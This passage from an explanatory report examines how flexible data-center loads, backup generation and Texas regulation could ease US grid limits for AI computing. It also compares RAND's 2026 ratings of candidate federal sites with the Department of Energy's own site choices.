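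RAND's high estimate, 106 GW, is 90 percent of that 118 GW. It also exceeds all the demand response in the country. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), reports that in 2023 customers of every kind had registered 33 GW in grid operators' programs and 31 GW in utilities' programs, with some overlap. Reaching 106 GW would probably take a legal requirement or a lot of new on-site generation.

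### Why backup generators usually stay off

Long-standing federal air rules let an emergency diesel generator run for as long as a blackout lasts, but otherwise for only 100 hours a year, mainly for testing and maintenance. The owner can use up to 50 of those hours for other purposes, but generally can't take payment for helping the grid. The Environmental Protection Agency also let these generators run for grid operators' emergency programs until a federal appeals court struck down that exemption in 2015. An owner who wants more hours usually needs a different permit and expensive exhaust controls.

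Tariffs are another obstacle. Most offer either firm or fully interruptible service, and many for large customers offer only firm service, according to *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). A data center willing to cut its draw for 40 hours a year therefore can't ask the utility to study it on that basis. Planners assume it will draw full power in the worst hour, so it has to wait for the same new lines and plants as everyone else.

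Brancucci and colleagues also want regulators to distinguish between two promises a data center can make. One is to the transmission owner, to draw less power when local lines are full, usually until an upgrade is finished. The other is to the grid operator, to draw less when the whole region is short of power. The first promise doesn't require a data center to cut its use during a regional shortage if the local lines have room.

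### How much room did the Duke study find?

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new load the existing system could serve if that load accepted occasional cuts. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that cover 95 percent of US peak demand. For each area, they took the highest summer and winter demand on record as the most the system could serve in that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted anything above the seasonal maximum as curtailment:

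curtailment rate = energy cut in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours).

Finally, they adjusted the new load until the average rate over the nine years matched a chosen limit.

| Curtailment limit | New load | Hours a year with any cut | Same energy as hours at full load | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 22 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 44 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 88 | 2.5 hours |
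| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 438 | 4.5 hours |

The fourth column follows from the definition, since 0.25 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year is about 22 hours. In 88 percent of the hours with a cut, the new load keeps at least half of its power.

At the 0.25 percent limit, an operator that used its generators in rotation would need each one for about 22 hours in an average year. That is within the 50 hours that federal rules allow, so the restriction on payment may be a bigger obstacle than the limit on hours. At the 1 percent limit, each generator would need to run for 88 hours, which is more than an ordinary emergency permit allows for diesel.

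The Duke study found the most room in PJM, where RAND expects available capacity to shrink. PJM could add 13 GW at the 0.25 percent limit and 24 GW at 1 percent. It has forecast about 24 GW of new data centers between 2025 and 2030, so in principle the existing system could serve all of them if they accepted the higher limit. Texas's main grid, ERCOT, has room for only 6.5 to 14.7 GW at the same limits.

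These totals are rough. Norris and colleagues left out transmission limits and the time that power plants need to start up or change output. They also assumed that a system able to meet a past peak can still do so, which is doubtful in PJM, whose latest capacity auction fell 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. But they counted no spare capacity at the peak itself, so their totals are much too low if S&P Global is right that the country has about 70 GW of it.

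The Duke figures can in principle be added to RAND's 82 GW, because they come from hours when existing plants are idle, while RAND counts new capacity. Adding RAND's 11 to 106 GW as well would count the same flexibility twice, because a data center can make the cuts in grid use that the Duke study requires by running a backup generator.

### What six sites in PJM would need

Brancucci and colleagues, from the software companies Camus and encoord and Princeton University, addressed the main gap in the Duke study by modeling power lines. They used real network data from one PJM utility to test a 500 MW data center hour by hour at each of six sites. Two sites, code-named Shark and Snake, could take the full load without cuts. At the other four, some of the supply would be conditional until the utility upgraded its lines.

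| Site | Firm supply | Hours of cuts a year | Largest cut | Longest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |

The firm supply and the largest cut add up to 435 MW at each site, because the data center in the model never draws its full 500 MW. Regional power shortages would add about 32 hours of cuts a year, mostly in extreme weather. The researchers estimate that a data center with equipment to cover both kinds of cut could reach full operation in about two years instead of five to seven.

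Long cuts are much harder to cover than short ones. Hare's longest cut would require 2,299 megawatt-hours. The proposed batteries hold 620 megawatt-hours, and the proposed 48 MW of gas generators could supply another 768 over 16 hours. Unless the batteries can recharge partway through, the remaining 911 megawatt-hours would have to come from slowing the computers enough to reduce their power use by an average of about 57 MW. At Koala, slowing the computers could cover the whole cut, but with no margin for error.

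The weakest part of the study is its assumption about the power supply for the firm share of the load. The researchers assume that each data center can contract with new solar farms, wind farms and groups of small customer-owned devices that together count for 158 MW of dependable capacity within two years. Because PJM counts only about 6 percent of new solar capacity as dependable, a single data center would need about 2,000 MW of solar. The 24 GW of data centers that PJM forecasts would need about 96 GW of solar, more than five times all the generating capacity PJM added from 2020 to 2024.

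If the solar farms aren't built, the data centers will need more gas. Koala already needs 202 MW of on-site gas generators for its firm supply and would need almost 400 MW without outside contracts. Flexible connections can therefore shorten the wait for power lines sooner than they can make up for missing power plants.

The savings for the wider system are also modest. In the model, each gigawatt of firm data center load adds $764 million to the cost of supply. Making 20 percent of that load flexible saves $78 million and avoids 273 MW of new plants and batteries. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, and Camus and encoord sell software for managing flexible connections.

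### Trials with working data centers

There is less evidence from real AI data centers. The research institute EPRI ran tests at a UK site in December 2025, as part of a program with technology companies and utilities. EPRI (2026) reports that high-performance AI data centers could adjust their power use in response to the grid without worsening service for users. The tests were designed around a new classification of flexible data centers. Some classes only have to respond to shortages of five hours or less, while another has to handle events of 24 hours or more. Hare's 16-hour cut would require the longer kind of response.

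Google has delayed non-urgent computing as part of its ordinary operations during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. It has since agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce or shift its electricity demand when the grid is under stress, the Nicholas Institute at Duke reports.

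Bitcoin miners in Texas have gone furthest in making their power use flexible. One company cut its load by as much as 95 percent at times of peak demand, and in one month it earned more from demand response than from mining. But a miner can stop at any moment without interrupting service to customers. An AI company can postpone some model training, but chatbot users expect answers within seconds. Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that answering users takes about 60 percent of the energy a model uses, and training about 30 percent.

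### What do idle chips cost?

Data centers have mostly stayed out of demand response. Their contracts often penalize interruptions, many buildings house several tenants who would all have to agree, and past payments were too small to be worth the trouble.

A rough calculation suggests that capacity payments now exceed what a data center would lose by switching off chips when the grid is short of power. EPRI and Epoch AI's cost estimate for AI capacity works out to $37 million per megawatt, or about $850 per megawatt-hour of use over five years. At the Duke study's 0.25 percent limit, a data center that simply switched off chips would lose 22 full-load hours a year, worth about $19,000 per megawatt. PJM's capacity price for the year starting in June 2024 was $28.92 per megawatt per day, or less than $11,000 a year, so taking part would have lost money. At the current price of $333.44, the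 payment would be about $122,000 a year.

The calculation covers only the cost of the equipment, and the lost revenue could be several times higher. Even so, idle chips are a weak reason to reject power cuts for a new data center that faces a long wait for firm power. Opening one month earlier gives it 730 more hours of operation, which is more than it would lose in 30 years of cuts at 22 hours a year. Data centers that already have firm service gain nothing from a faster connection, so utilities would have to pay them to take part.

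### Pollution, fuel and full lines

Diesel generators would pollute the air at some of the worst times, because demand often peaks on hot, sunny afternoons, when nitrogen oxides readily form smog. A common type, Tier 2, may emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. If 500 MW of them ran for 50 hours, they could emit up to 160 metric tons. In northern Virginia, many data centers would start their generators in the same few towns, concentrating the pollution there.

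Gas generators avoid much of that pollution but may not help in winter. If a region is short of power because its gas pipelines are full, a data center that switches to its own gas generator draws fuel from the same pipelines as the power plants. A small generator usually burns more gas per megawatt-hour than a large modern plant, so the switch could make the shortage worse. Diesel generators don't add to the demand on the pipelines because their fuel is stored on site.

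Adding flexible data centers would also increase fuel use during the rest of the year. Serving 76 GW of new load nearly around the clock would take about 660 TWh a year, roughly a sixth of current US electricity use. Existing plants could produce much of it, but gas and coal plants would run far more often.

As TechRepublic points out, flexibility does not create transmission capacity. A data center still needs a substation and lines that can carry its full load in normal hours. Several flexible data centers can also use up the capacity of the same line. Camus Energy (2026) says in its slides that the six PJM sites could take an extra 884 MW immediately, which is the sum of the conditional supply at the four limited sites. But the study tested each site as if the others weren't there, and two of the six are 10 miles apart. If data centers opened at all four limited sites, they would probably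 face more hours of cuts than the table shows, or have to accept less power.

Dynamic line ratings would help by making better use of the lines. With them, Koala could serve even a 700 MW data center without cuts, and Hare's cuts would fall from 35 hours to three. The ratings help most in winter, when PJM's lines are most often full.

### What Texas requires

Texas has gone further than most states in making flexibility a condition of service. Senate Bill 6, the state's 2025 law on large loads, requires non-critical large customers that connect to the transmission system after December 31, 2025, to take a share of the cuts when ERCOT orders forced outages. The law firm Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* explains that these customers must also pay $100,000 for a connection study and disclose whether their backup generation can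 cover at least half of their demand. They must also disclose any similar projects they are considering elsewhere in Texas, which should expose some phantom requests.

ERCOT learns from the backup disclosure which customers could leave the grid in an emergency without shutting down. An April 2025 draft of the bill (Texas Legislature, 2025) would have let ERCOT direct utilities to order these customers to start their generators or cut their load. The draft would not have let customers exceed emissions limits, so a data center that had used up its permitted diesel hours might have had to cut its computing.

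The law has separate rules for large customers that want to draw power directly from an existing plant next door. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the state's utility commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or set conditions. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) said that ERCOT planned to recommend that these customers cut their use before other firm customers do. In July 2026 the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on the condition that it cut its draw rapidly in emergencies, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026). The order also limited the data center's role in demand response programs, probably so that electricity customers don't pay it for cuts it already has to make.

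Cutting a data center's power during forced outages protects homes and hospitals, but it doesn't replace new capacity. Planners try to keep enough supply to avoid such outages, so they still have to plan for the data center's full load. In June 2026, the commission approved a route closer to what the PJM study proposes. It lets large customers connect if they allow ERCOT to cut their use when local lines are full, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

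Utility Dive reported that ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of large-load requests that month, nearly 90 percent of them from data centers. In September the commission adopted softer connection standards than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The queue under the governor's audit had grown to 474 GW, and ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

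In Texas, the room that the Duke study found for flexible service could cover roughly 30 to 65 percent of the 23 GW shortfall implied by the lower reading of RAND's figure for the state.

### The growth of on-site gas

Many data center companies are building their own power plants, mostly fueled by gas, instead of waiting for a flexible connection. Rabobank had counted 130 GW of these on-site plants by May 2026, but many will never open, partly because of the turbine shortage. Fuel is also a limit, since a gigawatt of gas generators at 40 percent efficiency burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. If all 130 GW used gas and ran around the clock, they would burn about 26 billion cubic feet a day, roughly a quarter of US production.

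These plants' effect on the grid depends on how companies connect and use them. The supplier Enchanted Rock offers generators that run a data center until the utility can connect it and then serve as backup. Once connected, the data center can draw from the grid for most of the year and switch to its own plant during shortages, a practice RAND wants tariffs to encourage. A data center that never connects puts no strain on the grid, but it can't share its spare power in an emergency. Texas may be encouraging companies to stay off the grid, because projects with no grid connection generally avoid ERCOT's connection process.

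## Which sites did RAND rate best for large AI data centers?

In March 2026 RAND rated 22 sites for large AI data centers and found only moderate potential at most of them. The top three were the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri and two sites in Texas, Stargate and Pantex. The Kansas City campus makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons, and workers at Pantex, near Amarillo, assemble and dismantle the weapons. Stargate is OpenAI's data center project, which has a campus in Abilene.

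Of the 22 sites, 17 belong to the Department of Energy, two are private data centers and three are retired power plants. The department's list of possible sites has 16 entries. One of them, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, offers land at two campuses, so RAND may have counted it twice.

### How the framework produces a rating

RAND assessed each site in five categories: energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, environmental factors, and governance and community. Energy supply presumably covers nearby power plants and fuel, and the energy system the lines and substations that deliver the power. Supporting infrastructure would include water, roads and fiber-optic cables. Environmental factors typically include flood risk, contamination and protected species. Governance and community probably covers land ownership, permits, taxes and local support.

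RAND's summary of the study doesn't give the criteria within each category, the weights or the sites' scores. Frameworks of this kind usually score a site in each category, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

site rating = sum of (category weight × category score).

The weights can decide the ranking. The two sites below are invented, with scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

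| Category | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 5 | 3 |
| Energy system | 4 | 2 |
| Supporting infrastructure | 2 | 4 |
| Environmental factors | 2 | 4 |
| Governance and community | 3 | 4 |
| **Rating with equal weights** | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| **Rating with 35% on each energy category, 10% on the others** | 3.85 | 2.95 |

Site B rates best by a narrow margin with equal weights, but Site A is well ahead when energy counts for most of the rating. Giving energy the most weight seems better suited to a study of where AI companies can get power by 2030.

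Power plant developers used to secure land, environmental permits and community approval before they asked for a grid connection, according to Latitude Media's *How to find the sweet spot for siting a data center*. From the late 2000s, some completed all those steps and then found that the grid was full. Latitude Media considers their experience a lesson for data center developers.

Adding up scores also lets a strength in one category make up for a disqualifying weakness in another. Site B's score of 2 for the energy system might mean that the local lines can't carry a large new load until 2035, no matter how much water or local support the site has. A stricter method would first reject any site that can't get enough power by 2030 and then rank the rest.

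Averaging also pushes ratings toward the middle. If each of the five scores were equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, independent of the others, and weighted equally, about 72 percent of sites, or about 16 of 22, would have an average rating in the middle third of the scale. Real scores are related, since a site near large power plants often has strong power lines as well, and this spreads the ratings out more. Still, the "moderate potential" ratings may partly be a result of the method.

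### Three federal sites compared

The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) describes the 16 federal sites and asks companies whether they would build there. Its description of Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is one of the fullest. The table sorts the department's facts about Argonne, Pantex and Kansas City into RAND's five categories.

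| Category | Argonne | Pantex | Kansas City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Two large nuclear power stations within 50 miles | Not given | Not given |
| Energy system | 345-kilovolt double line less than a mile away | Not given | Residential power service |
| Supporting infrastructure | Long-distance fiber cables, canal and river water | Not given | Residential water service, security fence |
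| Environmental factors | Low risk of natural disasters, some floodplains | Reservoirs and wells to build around, old contamination on part of the land | About 35 of 50 acres already clear |
| Governance and community | Federal land, state tax exemption for data centers | 380 federal acres, plus 5,700 acres that belong to Texas Tech University | Federal land among farms and scattered homes |

On these facts, Argonne looks much stronger than the other two. The department gives a target for it, a 1,000 MW data center on 110 acres that could start operating by 2028. Yet RAND ranked Pantex and Kansas City higher, so it must have used other information or given a lot of weight to something not in the table.

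The most likely explanation is the condition of the regional grids. Argonne and four other sites on the department's list, including Portsmouth in Ohio, are in PJM's territory, where RAND expects available capacity to fall. Abilene is in ERCOT, the grid that RAND expects to gain most of the new capacity. Pantex and Kansas City are in SPP, the Great Plains grid. Although Pantex is in Texas, a data center there would get neither ERCOT's new supply nor its faster connection rules. RAND expects little growth in most regions outside Texas, so SPP's advantage over PJM may be that its supply is shrinking less.

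Stargate's high rating is the least surprising of the three. Its first buildings in Abilene were running in 2025, so its developers had already solved many of the problems that the framework measures. The rating is a useful check on the method, because a low rating for a working site would have cast doubt on it. But other developers can't build there, so the rating doesn't help them choose a location.

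Kansas City's rating is the hardest to explain, because the site is only 50 acres. Argonne's plan is for about 9 MW per acre, as is a plan for 100 MW on 11 acres at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. At that density, Kansas City could hold about 450 MW of data centers, with no room for a power plant, while Pantex's 380 acres could hold about 3,500 MW. RAND seems to have rated sites more on their conditions than on how many gigawatts would fit there.

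Several other federal sites are limited by power or land. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, could supply only 100 MW for computing without new power sources or grid upgrades, and an existing computing center would need up to 70 MW of that. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory has 100 MW. Sandia National Laboratories offered two plots of about nine acres each, both of which need archaeological surveys before construction. Brookhaven, on Long Island, has 90 acres, but its proposal depends on a 750 MW gas plant that doesn't exist yet.

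Gaps in the data make any ranking of these sites less reliable. For Savannah River, in South Carolina, the Department of Energy asked developers for more detailed requirements before it would suggest a location. An analyst who has no power figure for a site can leave the criterion out, ask the local utility or assign a middle score. Middle scores would push even more sites into the moderate group. They would also favor a site with an undisclosed problem over one whose managers disclosed it, as those at Los Alamos did.

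### Rockport, Portsmouth and Wansley

RAND's researchers had already advised the Department of Energy on specific sites in December 2025. Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues estimated that the Rockport coal plant in Indiana could represent 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030, about 5 percent of RAND's 82 GW estimate. They called it the most feasible example of a single site that could make more power available to the grid.

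Rockport's two coal units can produce about 2.6 GW, and their owner had planned to close them in 2028. If the 4.2 GW estimate assumes that both units stay open, the remaining 1.6 GW must come from new equipment, such as gas turbines or batteries at the same site. RAND's measure of net available capacity would count the full 4.2 GW as a gain, provided that the original estimate had subtracted the coal units as retirements. But customers already use the coal units' output, so only the 1.6 GW would add to the power the region has today.

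The same paper names two medium-potential sites that could become high-potential if the department invested in them. Portsmouth is a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, and Wansley is a former coal plant in Georgia. Both sites already have land and grid connections from their earlier industrial use.

Investment can improve some category scores much more than others. Suppose a site scores 3 in all five categories, and the department pays for new power plants and lines that raise both energy scores to 5. With equal weights, the site's rating would rise from 3.0 to 3.8, in the top third of the scale. The same money would do little to reduce flood risk or a county board's opposition. The department therefore has more reason to invest in a site rated medium because of a weak grid than in one rated medium because of local opposition.

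The Department of Energy is now working with the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio to build 10 GW of generation at Portsmouth, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*. That is more than four times the 2.2 GW the site is designed for. Data centers on the site will have to use most of the new power, or the developers will need major new transmission lines.

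Federal money has also gone to the region around Wansley. In February 2026 the department closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power. It expects the loans to add more than 16 GW of reliable power. That is about half of the 33 GW RAND expected the whole US grid to gain by 2030, although some of the 16 GW may come from work on existing plants or arrive later. The department doesn't mention Wansley in its description of the loans.

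### Why the government chose different sites

The federal site program predates RAND's ratings. Hill's *Where are the 16 data center, AI infra federal sites?* reports that in January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration told the Defense and Energy departments to find and lease at least three federal sites for advanced AI data centers with clean power. The administration also asked for a list of ten sites where nuclear plants could supply data centers by 2035.

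The Trump administration expanded the program and set an earlier deadline. In April 2025 it named the 16 candidate sites and aimed to have data centers operating by the end of 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). The next month, RAND's researchers sent comments on which sites were of interest, how to power them and what problems to expect. RAND published the comments as *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025).

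In July 2025 the government chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River. None of them is in RAND's top three. RAND's ratings came out eight months later, so the government couldn't have used them. It also couldn't have chosen Stargate, which is private, but it could have chosen Pantex or Kansas City.

The Department of Energy seems to have wanted room to build new power plants. Its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) describes the four sites as well suited to both data centers and new generation, and cites an executive order on advanced nuclear reactors. The Idaho site covers 890 square miles and has hosted 52 reactors. Savannah River covers 310 square miles, and Paducah has 3,556 acres. The land at Oak Ridge is about five miles from a proposed nuclear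 plant of up to 800 MW. Kansas City has only 50 acres, which leaves much less room for power plants.

RAND looked for places where enough power might be available by 2030, and mainly concluded that developers should reuse existing infrastructure. A large, empty site with nuclear expertise could therefore do well in the government's selection but only moderately in RAND's. In Idaho, for example, a major transmission project near the laboratory is not due to enter service until October 2028, almost a year after the government's target date for having data centers running.

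Companies' preferences probably mattered more than security in the government's decision to pass over Pantex and Kansas City. Both are part of the nuclear weapons program, but so is Savannah River, which was chosen even though it processes tritium, a radioactive gas used in the weapons. The department said its April request had drawn "enormous interest" and helped it choose the sites, but it doesn't publish which companies wanted which ones.

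### What companies have agreed to build

By late 2026, developers had large plans for several of the sites, but most still lacked a final lease, a permit or a regulator's approval.

| Site | Plan | Status at last report |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 10 GW of generation, plus data centers | Partners chosen, lease work under way in August 2026 |
| Paducah | 1.8 GW data center campus, 2 GW of gas plants, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Partners chosen, power agreement needed state approval in July 2026 |
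| Savannah River | 1 GW data center, about 2 GW of on-site generation | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | None | Department turned down proposals for now, August 2026 |
| Texas Tech land beside Pantex | 2.6 GW power complex and four nuclear reactors | Framework agreement for the complex, reactors under federal review in October 2026 |

The Paducah project is the best documented. The investment company Brookfield would build and run the data centers, and NextEra Energy would build the power plants and batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The companies plan to invest more than $100 billion and expect to finish construction in 2031, so at least part of the project will miss RAND's 2030 cutoff.

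The department says the project's generation and storage would exceed the campus's needs, leaving extra electricity for the grid. The surplus would be large for a few hours at a time but small over a whole day. At full output, the gas plants would produce 48 gigawatt-hours a day, and a campus drawing 1.8 GW would use about 43, leaving about 5 gigawatt-hours, or a steady supply of 0.2 GW. With the batteries also discharging, the site could send out up to 2.8 GW for a few hours if the lines could carry it. If the gas plants failed for a day or more, the campus would have to draw on the grid or shut down much of its computing.

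At Savannah River, the engineering company Amentum plans to start with gas and move to nuclear power later. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the Energy Department's weapons program, chose Amentum to negotiate a lease but stresses that this is not a final award (NNSA, 2026). The site can no longer meet the original target of opening a data center by the end of 2027. Even a fast 18-month build that began after the July 2026 announcement would finish in 2028.

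The Department of Energy has put its plans for data centers at Oak Ridge on hold. In October 2025, it asked for proposals for two pieces of land there, of 95 and 150 acres. More than half of the larger one belongs to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. Companies submitted proposals, but the department declined them to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. It hasn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

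The activity near Pantex is in private projects, not on the weapons plant's own land. Fermi America is developing Project Matador on Texas Tech land next to the plant, probably including some of the 5,700 acres on the government's list. In August 2026, it signed a framework agreement with Hillcore for a 2.6 GW power complex, according to *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US* (Pattanaik, 2026). Such agreements usually leave important terms for later contracts. Fermi America had also found its first major customer but was running short of time to raise more cash, according to *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* (Bleeker, 2026).

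Fermi America also wants to build four large reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Project Matador Nuclear Units 1-4; Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) was open for public comment until November 23, and the commission still has to decide whether to license the reactors. The two most recently finished US reactors of this design, in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. The Matador reactors therefore won't supply power in 2030, though the 2.6 GW complex could if the company can pay for it.

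These projects give RAND's ratings some support. The area around Pantex attracted private developers, and Portsmouth received a huge investment after RAND said federal backing could raise its potential. Progress at the sites the government chose is weaker evidence that it chose well, because companies can build on federal land only where the government invites them. Kansas City might also have attracted good proposals if the department had asked for them.

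### Local opposition and sites outside the sample

Local politics can change faster than the other factors RAND rated. The two counties around Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane, have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. The moratoriums don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules, and the department didn't give them as a reason for turning down the proposals. Still, an analyst who scored community support there in 2025 would probably lower the score now.

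Opposition is also widespread. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) reported that by May 2026, state legislators had filed more than 300 data center bills in over 30 states, including at least 12 proposals for moratoriums. It also counted more than 140 local groups that were blocking or delaying about $60 billion of investment. The firm advises developers on these projects, so it has a reason to emphasize the risk, but the Oak Ridge moratoriums are consistent with its findings.

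Building on federal land can spare a developer some zoning disputes, but the developer is still subject to some state and local decisions. The department expected developers on its land to comply with state and local electricity rules, including those for grid connections. In Kentucky, the state's utility commission must approve the agreement to supply the Paducah campus. Local customers who think the project will raise their bills can pressure the commission.

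Nearly four fifths of RAND's sites are federal, while most US data centers are on private land. The ranking therefore shows which of the 22 sites are better, but not where in the country a company should build. A private site with a spare substation in western Texas might be better than all of them. The list also includes only three retired power plants, a very small sample of a type of site that RAND considers promising.

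Other researchers have studied wider areas. *Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers* (2026) compares counties, considering power plants, storage, the grid, fiber and water together. The US Geological Survey published a broader spatial analysis of federal land, *Colocating artificial intelligence data centers with energy infrastructure on Federal public lands* (Whipple, Kurth and colleagues, 2026). This kind of analysis can reveal places that nobody has nominated, but a county that looks excellent on average may have no suitable plot for sale.

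The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a third approach, which is to stop leaving the choice of site to developers, who then wait years for a grid connection, and to combine better siting with flexible power use. Flexibility could also change RAND's ranking. A site whose lines are full for only 40 hours a year would score poorly for a data center that needs full power at all times, but it could suit one that can run on batteries during those hours.
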